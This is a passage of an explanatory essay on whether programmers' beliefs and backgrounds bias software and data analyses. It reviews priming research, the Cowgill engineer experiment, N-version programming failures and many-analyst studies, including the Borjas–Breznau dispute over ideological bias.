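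However, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other experiments make the philosopher's story look less promising. In one, 312 people gave a synonym for either "beast" or "virus" and then read a report on crime that used neither word. The two groups' suggestions about crime did not differ. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by giving people a way to understand the problem, and that bringing a word to mind isn't enough. Unlike "crime is a beast," which describes the problem itself, "a life filled with harmony and balance" describes a philosopher and not the puzzle's row of letters. Readers who connect the philosopher's life with the puzzle have probably taken it as a hint, and for those who don't, the story resembles the synonym task that had no effect.

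The beast and virus effect is disputed. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the original studies had no neutral version of the report, so nobody could tell whether the beast, the virus or both had changed people's minds. They added one that called crime a "problem". They also tested a version without other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their views on crime policy before and after reading.

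*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* found no effect of the metaphors in any of its four experiments. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement, but by about the same amount whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, which was enough to detect a medium-sized effect but gave less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so the fourth had 1,026. Participants got a score from 0 to 2 for how strongly they favoured enforcement. The beast metaphor should have produced the highest average, but the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

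The original team responded with new experiments that again found an effect, and explained why their critics hadn't found one. One of the five policies was a neighbourhood watch scheme, which people saw as a form of enforcement in 2011 but as closer to social reform by 2014, so the old scoring misclassified it. When the original team updated the scoring and took people's existing attitudes to crime into account, they found an effect in their critics' data as well. This is a reasonable defence, since the meaning of a policy can change, but it also implies that the effect is small enough to appear or vanish depending on how researchers classify one option out of five. Metaphors probably influence some judgements in some circumstances, but nobody can yet predict which ones reliably enough to assume that they influence programmers.

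### How reliable is priming?

Psychologists use the word "priming" for effects that vary widely in reliability. People recognise the word "nurse" slightly faster if they have just seen "doctor", and laboratories have reproduced this kind of result for decades. The claim that stray words change what people decide or do goes much further.

The most famous evidence for the bigger claim is an experiment that John Bargh and colleagues published in 1996. Students who had rearranged sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida", then walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. They found slowing only in a further experiment in which the people running the sessions expected it. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 psychological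 experiments with 36 groups of participants. Two of the experiments tested whether a glimpse of an American flag or of money changes people's political or economic attitudes, and the project found neither effect. Anchoring, by contrast, was among the project's strongest results.

Other kinds of priming have gone a long time without a strict test. Many psychology textbooks include the idea that reminders of death make people cling more tightly to their culture's values. *Registered Replication Report* (2025) describes considerable doubt about the size of such effects. It also notes that nobody had run a preregistered replication (one with methods fixed in advance) of the related finding that these reminders bring thoughts of death to mind.

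The results from the philosopher's story fit this record fairly well. Later in the survey, participants were asked to suggest words similar to "harmony and equality". Computer science students who had read the balance story suggested "balance" or "fairness" more than twice as often as the control group, and the other cohorts showed smaller differences in the same direction. The words had evidently stayed in people's memories, a kind of priming that psychologists can reproduce. The evidence that the words also changed the imaginary program is much weaker, and the hint in the instructions could explain it.

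Johansen and colleagues call their work exploratory and invite others to repeat it, ideally with more than 1,300 participants. Nobody appears to have published a replication, so the evidence that psychology students would program the game differently still comes from 31 people who took a different version of the survey from everyone else.

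## Which contributes more, the programmer or the data?

Cowgill and colleagues ran a more realistic test than the letter puzzle, whose participants only imagined a program. In 2019, they had about 400 machine learning engineers build working programs, varied the data, and recorded who the engineers were. Each program predicted how well people do in maths from the sort of facts that appear on a job application. The programs all made predictions for the same 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

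The four-page summary of the results gives the direction of each finding but no effect sizes. For the full results, it refers readers to a 44-page manuscript that Cowgill and colleagues posted in June 2020. No journal version seems to have followed, since Cowgill's academic CV (2026) lists only a 2020 conference version.

### One assignment for everyone

About 80% of the engineers were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were freelancers from an online platform, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. (Cowgill and colleagues report 60 freelancers, or 20% of the sample, but 60 is 15% of 400.) Of all the engineers, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were white, 15% were Indian and about 5% were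 Black or Latino.

The data came from an international survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which gives adults a standardised maths test. The researchers therefore knew the real score of everyone whose score the programs had to predict. They randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- biased training data
- representative training data
- biased training data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
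- biased training data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample

In their registered study plan, Cowgill and colleagues describe the biased data as a convenience sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, with a selection bias against women. If such a sample leaves out many of the women who are good at maths, a program trained on it will predict that women will do badly. The 20,000 people in the final test were representative in all four conditions, so the program would underestimate many of the women among them.

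Within each condition, the researchers also randomly varied the students' incentives. Some students had to reach higher accuracy to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. The freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

To look for discrimination, Cowgill and colleagues used an audit manipulation that changed only a person's gender. Suppose a program predicts 270 points for a man and 262 for a woman whose application is otherwise identical. The gap of 8 points isn't necessarily a mistake, because women with that education and job might really score 8 points lower on average. With the real scores, the researchers could check this by calculating

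error for women = average of (predicted score − actual score) over all the women

A negative result means that the program underestimates women. The two measures can give different results, because a program that ignores gender passes the audit but may still underestimate women. The summary does not specify which measure each finding is based on.

### What "mostly" means

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased predictions are "mostly caused by biased training data". This is the experiment's best-supported finding, because a computer assigned the data at random. Engineers given representative data wrote less biased programs, and the difference can't be due to better engineers choosing better data.

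The relative contribution of the data and the programmers is harder to interpret, because it depends on how biased the data were. Suppose the biased sample lowers the average prediction for women by 6 points, while replacing one type of engineer with another changes it by 1 point. The data then matter six times as much as the programmer. With the same engineers and a sample half as skewed, the data might matter only three times as much. Cowgill and colleagues describe their sample's flaws as realistic, which is the right aim, but data have no standard amount of bias.

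The engineers also varied less than programmers in general, because most were learning the same techniques on the same university course. An experiment that compares a large change in the data with small differences between programmers will tend to show that the data matter more.

Part of the data's effect comes through the programmer. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to greater effort and the rest to the data directly. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to the incentives. Their explanation is that an hour of work improves a program more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to keep working.

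Another possible explanation is that some engineers with biased data stopped early because they thought their programs were already accurate enough to pass. Engineers usually check a program on some of the records they were given. If those records come from a biased sample, the program can do well on them and badly on everyone else. If this explanation is right, a small representative test set might have made these engineers work longer, even without better training data.

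Klein (2020), reporting on a talk by Cowgill in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, writes that both the data and the programmers affected the results, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. This is a fair description, but it differs from the popular claim about biased programmers. An engineer who works less because there is less to gain isn't putting a prejudice into the code. If more extra credit led to a less biased program from the same data, that would count as bias transfer, since extra credit is part of the programmer's context and has nothing to do with maths scores. But the cause would be effort, which need not involve a mental shortcut.

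### A reminder and a guide

The simple reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, with less effect on bias. A program's average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The variance measures how widely the errors are scattered around their average. Suppose five engineers write programs whose average errors for women are −12, −9, −5, −1 and +2 points. These errors average −5, and their squares average 51. If a reminder had changed the errors to −7, −6, −5, −4 and −3, the average would still be −5, but the average of the squares would fall to 27. The reminder would have prevented the worst mistakes and made the typical program more accurate, but women's scores would still be 5 points too low on average.

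This shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of bias, although the registered plan proposed to use it that way. Someone who looked only at the squared errors would conclude that the reminder had nearly halved the problem.

The technical guide described methods such as giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If women in technical jobs make up 2% of a sample but 8% of the population, the program counts each of them four times. This method requires some knowledge of the population, which the engineers could have taken from the 20,000 applications. It also assumes that the few women in the sample are typical of those missing from it. If the sample left out the women with the highest scores, counting the others four times would not replace those scores.

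Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow it. Overall, the group given the guide wrote worse programs than the group given only the reminder. The researchers assigned the guide at random, so the comparison between the two groups is sound. They couldn't randomly assign understanding, however, so the engineers who understood the guide may have been more skilled and might have written less biased programs even without it.

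The researchers had partly foreseen this. They wrote in the registered plan that programmers might not understand the new techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

### Did it matter who wrote the program?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. These results count against a common version of the programmer account, in which software is biased against women because men write most of it. They are weaker evidence if the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

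The 8.2 million predictions help less here than one might expect. They make it possible to measure the bias of each program precisely, but a comparison of male and female programmers still rests on about 400 people. About 116 of them were women and 284 were men. If the bias of programs varies equally within the two groups, the standard error of the difference between them, in standard deviations, is

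√(1/116 + 1/284) ≈ 0.11

Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.31 standard deviations here. Adjusting for the engineers' experience and experimental condition might lower the detectable difference somewhat.

Gender differences in software work can easily be smaller than that. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) analysed 60,000 mock interviews for software engineers and found that women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's. This difference is in how people judge programmers, so it doesn't predict how biased programmers' code will be, but it gives an idea of scale. By the simple calculation above, an experiment with 400 engineers would detect a difference of this size only about one time in five.

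A difference would be even harder to detect for minority engineers. If the comparison is between Black or Latino engineers and everyone else, one group has about 20 people, and the difference would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations to be detected reliably.

The purest test of bias transfer would use only the engineers with representative data. With about 100 engineers in that condition, 29 of them women, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 0.62 standard deviations. The experiment can rule out a large effect of the programmer's gender across all the conditions, but it provides little evidence about small or moderate effects, particularly with representative data.

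The implicit bias result has further weaknesses. In an implicit association test about gender and careers, people sort words as quickly as they can using two keys. In one round, the same key is for male names and words about careers, and the other key is for female names and words about family. In another round, careers go with female names and family with male names. The score is roughly

(average time when careers go with women − average time when careers go with men) / standard deviation of all the times

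A high score means the person responded more slowly when careers shared a key with women, which psychologists interpret as an automatic association between men and careers.

People who take such tests twice often get quite different scores, with a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two attempts. This noise hides real relationships. If people's underlying associations had a correlation of 0.15 with the bias of their programs, the correlation with their test scores would be about

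0.15 × √0.5 ≈ 0.11

A sample of 400 would detect that only slightly more than half the time.

The test was also about careers, but the programs predicted maths scores. Someone can associate men with careers without expecting women to be bad at maths. The test measures reactions that take less than a second, while an engineer working on graded homework has hours to notice and correct a first impression, so even an accurately measured automatic association might have little influence on this kind of work.

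Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the task left the engineers few ways to express a bias. The researchers had already chosen the prediction target and the data, and the programs produced a continuous score, so nobody had to choose a cut-off. The target and the cut-off made the most difference in the hospital program and the loan example. The engineers could still decide how to use the features, which type of model to train and how to handle awkward records, but they could not decide, for example, that "good at maths" meant having a degree in it.

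The programmers also had a reason to avoid bias. Their marks and bonuses depended on accuracy for a representative group of people, so a program that underestimated women would lose them points. An engineer who privately believed that women are bad at maths would have done best to rely on the data instead. Programmers at a bank may have no such check, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

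This is a reason to apply the result only to similar tasks, not to assume that an effect exists. When somebody else has set the target and tests the finished program on representative data, hiring women instead of men probably won't make the average program much less biased.

### Errors in common

Cowgill and colleagues did find that the engineers' demographics mattered in one way. Programs by engineers from the same demographic group had correlated prediction errors, particularly for gender. If one man's program overestimated a person, another man's program was more likely than a woman's to overestimate the same person.

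This makes a difference when a company averages the predictions of two programs. Suppose the errors of each program have variance s², and the correlation between them is r. The variance of their average is

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

Suppose the errors of every program have variance s². If the errors of two men's programs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their predictions only reduces the variance to 0.9s², so the second program adds little. If the errors of a man's and a woman's programs have a correlation of 0.4, averaging reduces the variance to 0.7s². These correlations are invented, but they show why a mixed pair can be more accurate than two men even if all the individual programs are equally accurate.

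Adding more programs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. For n programs, the variance of the average is

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten programs leaves a variance of 0.82s², which is higher than the variance for two programs with a correlation of 0.4. Adding more programs never brings the variance below rs², where r is the correlation between programs and s² is the variance of a single program.

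Cowgill and colleagues describe the second program in a mixed pair as adding "equally predictive but uncorrelated information". The programs' errors can hardly be uncorrelated, because all the programs work from the same applications. If someone is much better at maths than their application suggests, every program will tend to underestimate them. The practical benefit comes from a lower correlation, even if it isn't zero.

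Averaging doesn't remove an error that both programs share on average. If each program underestimates women by b points on average, the average squared error for women is

b² + s²(1 + r) / 2

With b = 5 and s² = 100, this is 115 for the pair with a correlation of 0.8 and 95 for the pair with a correlation of 0.4. The mixed pair is more accurate, but it still underestimates women by 5 points. The experiment found no evidence that women's programs are less biased than men's, so there is no reason to expect a mixed pair to be less biased than two men.

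VentureBeat originally ran its article on the experiment under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected it. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but the experiment supports a claim about compounding errors, most of which may have nothing to do with a person's gender.

The correlation doesn't show bias transfer either, but it may be a sign that engineers' backgrounds affect their design choices. Men might prefer one set of models and features and women another, and the two sets could produce different mistakes but the same average bias. The proportions qₚ in the formula for bias transfer would then differ between men and women, but the differences would cancel out in the sum. They might not cancel out in a task where the choices popular among men happened to be less fair.

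Another possible explanation is that the engineers talked to each other. For most of them the task was homework, which students often discuss with their friends. If men on the course mostly talked to other men, their programs would resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with how men think. Cowgill and colleagues adapted the design to deal with cheating and contamination between the experimental conditions, but even an innocent conversation about which model to use could produce some correlation. An analysis of the freelancers alone could test this, since they were less likely to know each other, though 60 people is a small sample.

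The registered plan partly shows which findings the researchers set out to test. It includes the comparison between biased and representative data, the reminder, the guide, the incentives and a comparison between men and other programmers. Its public part does not mention the implicit association test, hours of work or correlated errors, and it leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. Part of the registry entry is private, so the researchers may have planned more. They registered the plan on 20 May 2019, 17 days after the experiment began. They planned to recruit 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers, more than three times as many freelancers as took part. It would be sensible to treat the correlated errors as a promising result that needs a second experiment.

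### Programs that fail together

Engineers had run into correlated errors decades earlier, when they tried to make software safer by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input, and the majority will almost always be right.

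Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and 27 programs passed an initial test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

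The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But they failed together far too often. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 cases and one from Irvine on 936. If their failures were independent, one would expect them to coincide on

2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 2

cases. They coincided on 325. Across all 27 programs, at least two failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

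Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To compare two angles, four of the programmers compared their cosines, which is fine in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes.

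Voting reduces failures even when programs' failures are correlated, but by less than it would if they were independent. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), report that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. Their original figures imply that these groups would have failed on only about one case in a million if the programs had failed independently. A separate group led by NASA also found that failures weren't independent.

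*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Having the programs vote in groups of three again reduced failures.

These failures suggest a limit to what a more varied team can achieve, although failing to follow a specification is different from wrongly predicting someone's maths score. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Twelve of the programmers had degrees, in subjects from mathematics to astronomy, while most of the others were still working towards their first. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

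## Do analysts' beliefs shape results from the same data?

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked from a detailed specification, so every test case had a right answer. Data analysts often get only a dataset and a question, and they have to decide which records to use, what to measure and which statistical model to fit. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data. The teams write working code, and the organisers can ask them beforehand what they think or hope the answer is. Such studies are therefore the closest thing to large-scale evidence on whether programmers' beliefs affect their results, although the teams don't build products.

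### Red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

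Silberzahn and colleagues expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

The teams had adjusted for 21 combinations of other facts, such as a player's position or height. Some of these choices were debatable. Ten teams adjusted for a player's club or the country of his league, but the data recorded these only at the time of collection, and many of the red cards came from earlier seasons, when players were at other clubs. When the teams began comparing results, one team leader realized that this adjustment might explain why some of them had found nothing.

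Before the teams saw the data, their leaders rated how likely it was that referees give dark-skinned players more red cards. Silberzahn and colleagues report that neither these beliefs nor the analysts' expertise readily explained why the results differed. But 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between beliefs and results. The correlation would have to be about 0.5, which is very strong for this kind of research, for a sample this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

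### Immigration and the welfare state

A later study had more than twice as many teams. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as state pensions and health care. The teams received up to five rounds of an international opinion survey and immigration figures. They first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed their own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

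Of the 73 teams, 71 produced numerical results, totaling 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams also reached different conclusions. Some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all. The teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it.

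Some of this disagreement may come from how loosely the question was specified. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the study tested several hypotheses, because the teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy. If immigration made people more supportive of public health care and less supportive of unemployment benefits, a team that studied one and a team that studied the other could disagree and both be right. An employer's request for a model that identifies "good" employees is similarly underspecified.

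The researchers had answered questions about their own attitudes to immigration and about whether they thought the claim was true. Neither answer correlated significantly with a team's average result. In a statistical analysis of the variation between estimates, the researchers' characteristics accounted for at most 1.2% and the recorded design decisions for 2.6%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that most of the variation came from small, idiosyncratic decisions. On this account, swapping one analyst for another changes the result unpredictably, which adds variance rather than bias.

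### The same teams, sorted by attitude

Nate Breznau, who led that study, later reached a different conclusion with the economist George Borjas. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they sorted the study's 71 teams with numerical results, 158 researchers in all, by their members' attitudes.

Before any analysis, each researcher rated, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed), how their country's immigration laws should change. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members chose 5 or 6. Because opponents of immigration were so rare, they usually classified a team as anti-immigration if even one member chose 1 or 2.

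They describe each estimate as the change in the probability that a person supports a social policy when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −0.019 therefore means support falls by 1.9 percentage points.

| Type of team | Teams | Estimates | Average estimate | Strongly negative estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | 0.014 | 2.8% |
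| Moderate | 31 | 544 | −0.008 | 8.6% |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | −0.019 | 11.9% |

The last column gives the share of estimates that were statistically significant and in the lowest tenth of all estimates. Pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams each produced 16 such estimates, although the percentages are very different. The median team submitted 12 estimates, so the anti-immigration teams' 16 could have come from one or two teams.

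The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differ by only 0.033. Borjas and Breznau weighted the data so that each team counted equally, and adjusted for the team's size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and mix of disciplines. The gap then grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 (p = 0.008). That is large compared with the spread of the estimates, 80% of which fell between −0.071 and 0.052, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15.

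If the gap is real, it has more to do with what researchers want than with what they expect. Those who expected immigration to reduce support for social policies were no more likely to find that it does. Attitudes to immigration were almost uncorrelated with that expectation (−0.08). This doesn't fit the usual account of confirmation bias, which is about beliefs rather than wishes.

### Five decisions

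Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to five design decisions:

- whether to combine the survey's questions on different policies into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive each year
- whether to use a model that allows for similarities between people surveyed in the same country and year
- whether to include every available country
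- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these decisions. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau calculated the average of all the estimates that came from it. They then replaced every team's actual estimates with these averages and measured the gap again. It was 0.058, so by their calculation the five decisions account for

0.058 / 0.085 ≈ 68%

of the difference between pro- and anti-immigration teams.

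The difference between the two sides comes from combinations of decisions rather than any single decision, as it often did in the multiverse analysis of census data. Both sides used every available country in about a quarter of their models, for example. But only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

That last fact also weakens the calculation. Suppose only one team, an anti-immigration one, uses a certain combination, and its estimates average −0.2 because of a typing error in its code. The average for that combination is then also −0.2, so the calculation attributes the whole result to the five decisions. If every team had used a different combination, the calculation would have attributed 100% of the gap to the decisions, whatever had caused it. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this problem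 could be substantial. Borjas and Breznau also chose the five decisions from 103 recorded ones when they already had the teams' results.

Borjas and Breznau also have separate evidence about the quality of the teams' designs, which other participants had rated without seeing the results or knowing whose designs they were. Moderate teams got the best ratings on average, 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.03 above for anti-immigration teams and 0.33 below for pro-immigration teams. People with strong views may have chosen worse designs, or the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no effect. Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

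### Belief, design choice, result

Borjas and Breznau blame the earlier null result on a statistical mistake. They have in mind a chain of causes:

belief → design choice → result

The design choice is a mediator, meaning that the belief affects the result through it. In 2022, the main statistical model included both the researchers' attitudes and their design choices. Such a model compares researchers who hold different beliefs but made the same choices. If beliefs affect results only by changing those choices, the model will show no effect of belief.

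A researcher could easily make the same mistake with the bank's programmers. In the earlier example, programmers with a banking background chose the higher cut-off more often than others did, which led to a bias transfer of 6 points. But whoever wrote the program, the gap between the two groups of applicants is 30 points with the higher cut-off and 10 points with the lower one. A researcher who controlled for the cut-off would therefore conclude that the programmer's background made no difference, even though it had affected the choice of cut-off.

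More generally, suppose that each unit of belief changes the design choice by b, and that each unit of design choice changes the result by a. If belief also affects the result by some other route, with an effect of c, then

total effect of belief = ab + c

A model that controls for the design choice estimates only c, the effect of analysts' beliefs on results that doesn't pass through that choice. Bias transfer through design choices is ab, the effect of beliefs on the choices multiplied by the effect of the choices on results, so anyone who wants to measure it should leave those choices out of the model.

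Borjas and Breznau are right about this, but it can't be the whole reason the conclusion changed. Breznau and colleagues had also reported simple correlations between attitudes and results, without adjusting for design choices, and these weren't significant either. Borjas and Breznau report in the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) that the unadjusted gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, which isn't significant by the usual standard. When they adjust only for academic discipline, the gap doubles to 0.10. The finding therefore depends on adding discipline to the model as well as on leaving design choices out.

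There is a case for adding it. Discipline could be a confounder, something that affects both belief and result, since a sociology department and an economics department may attract people with different politics and teach them different methods. Suppose that pro-immigration teams get estimates 0.10 higher than anti-immigration teams in both disciplines, but that sociologists' methods give lower estimates than economists' methods:

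| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociologists | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Economists | 0.10 | 0.00 |

If eight of ten pro-immigration teams are sociologists and eight of ten anti-immigration teams are economists, the averages are 0.02 and −0.02. The gap between them is 0.04 because the difference in methods offsets most of the effect of belief. Adjusting for discipline recovers the true gap of 0.10.

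Statisticians call this suppression, and a researcher who relies on it needs a reason to think it occurred. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who warn that suppression is rare and that apparent cases more often indicate a badly specified model. They object that Borjas and Breznau never explain why discipline would have hidden the effect.

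### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers. Their main objection is that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradict the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded disciplines to include these teams, the effect of attitudes was no longer significant.

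The four teams are still in the data, but they don't affect the estimated gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams because of how the regression adjusts for categories. It gives each category its own correction, which moves all the teams in that category up or down together. If a category contains only one team, the correction can match that team's average exactly. Suppose the only team with a particular mix of disciplines is pro-immigration and has an average estimate of −0.10. The correction for that mix accounts for the low estimate. Had the average been +0.10, a different correction would have fitted just as well, so the team's average doesn't affect the gap.

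Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error. They also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper, and report that the effect is indistinguishable from zero with the earlier paper's methods. The 2022 paper does describe the estimates in standardised units, while the 2026 paper describes them as changes in probability.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. They add that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. In a preprint of the reply, they also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased, because the two have rechecked more than ten studies and found problems in every one. That record might be a sign of bias, but people tend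 to recheck studies they already suspect, and the record doesn't show whether four teams dropped out of a comparison.

The two sides therefore agree on the published figures but not on whether the model behind them was reasonable. It may be wrong to call a category with only one team an "error". If disciplines differ a lot in their methods, we can't learn much about the effect of attitudes from a team with no counterpart, so it makes some sense for the model to ignore it. Still, it is worrying that a finding about 71 teams depends on how someone classified four of them.

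Each side also ran many alternative models, with opposite results. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of 883 models, at a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10). According to the passages in the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it. Both results depend on which models each pair chose to run.

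Two results in Borjas and Breznau's own tables count against the charge that their finding is fragile. When they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, which should leave fewer teams in a category of their own, the gap was 0.068 (standard error 0.028). When they compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with all the others, so that the result didn't rest on nine anti-immigration teams, the difference was 0.04 (standard error 0.02). But both models still adjust for discipline, so they don't resolve the question about suppression.

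The finding is best treated as a hypothesis, and Borjas and Breznau call their own analysis exploratory. But failing to detect an effect with nine anti-immigration teams is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The blog post therefore goes too far in suggesting that the study arguably showed no detectable bias. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes both zero and an effect larger than the one Borjas and Breznau reported.

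A reader's comment under the blog post questions a more basic assumption by Borjas and Breznau, that supporters of immigration would like a positive estimate. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state, so they would welcome a negative estimate. The assumption is probably true of most academics, but nobody asked the participants which result they would prefer.

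### From an estimate to a product

Even a robust gap between the teams might not come from their attitudes, because those attitudes weren't randomly assigned. The pro-immigration teams scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on statistical skill than the anti-immigration teams, and more skilled teams tended to get higher estimates. The gap could therefore reflect skill rather than bias transfer. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for skill as far as the survey measured it, but other differences may remain.

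Researchers can't randomly assign political beliefs to people, but they can instruct AI analysts to hold them, as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) does. With people, they can randomise whether a result matches what the person expects. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, did this with candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The candidates took a coding test in which it was easy to make a simple mistake. The mistake led to an expected result for some candidates and an unexpected one for others. Candidates were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

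This is better evidence of a mechanism than the immigration study provides, because participants were randomly assigned to get a surprising result or not. It also resembles what Borjas and Breznau call a benign interpretation of their own finding, in which researchers with limited time stop looking once they have a result that makes an appealing story. Something similar could happen at the bank if a bug made the program underestimate the income of self-employed applicants and reject most of them. A programmer who thinks of self-employed people as risky borrowers might see nothing odd and move on, while one whose parents ran a shop might look for the bug, even though both have the same data and specification and neither wants to discriminate. But Ferman and Finamor's experiment measured whether people found a mistake, not whether a finished product treated anyone unfairly.

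Beliefs could also matter less in building a product than in estimating an effect. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, so the teams could never find out that they were wrong. The bank will at least learn whether the people it approved repaid their loans. Colleagues, testers and managers may also question a programmer's strange choice before it affects any customer.

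Perhaps the most important difference between analysts and programmers is what they can see while they work. An analyst who tries several models sees each estimate and whether it makes immigration look good or bad. An analyst who wants a particular answer can then lean towards a model that gives it, perhaps without realising. A programmer who builds a loan model usually sees its accuracy, but sees approval rates for men and women only after deciding to calculate them. Without those rates, the programmer can't steer the program towards a preferred gap by trial and error. But a wrong assumption about who has a credit card or a phone can change the program before there are any results.

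## What changes when AI writes the code?

The analysts in those studies wrote their own code, but many programmers now describe a task to an AI system and review what it produces. In April 2026 Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) gives an April 2025 figure of 20–30% for some projects at Microsoft.

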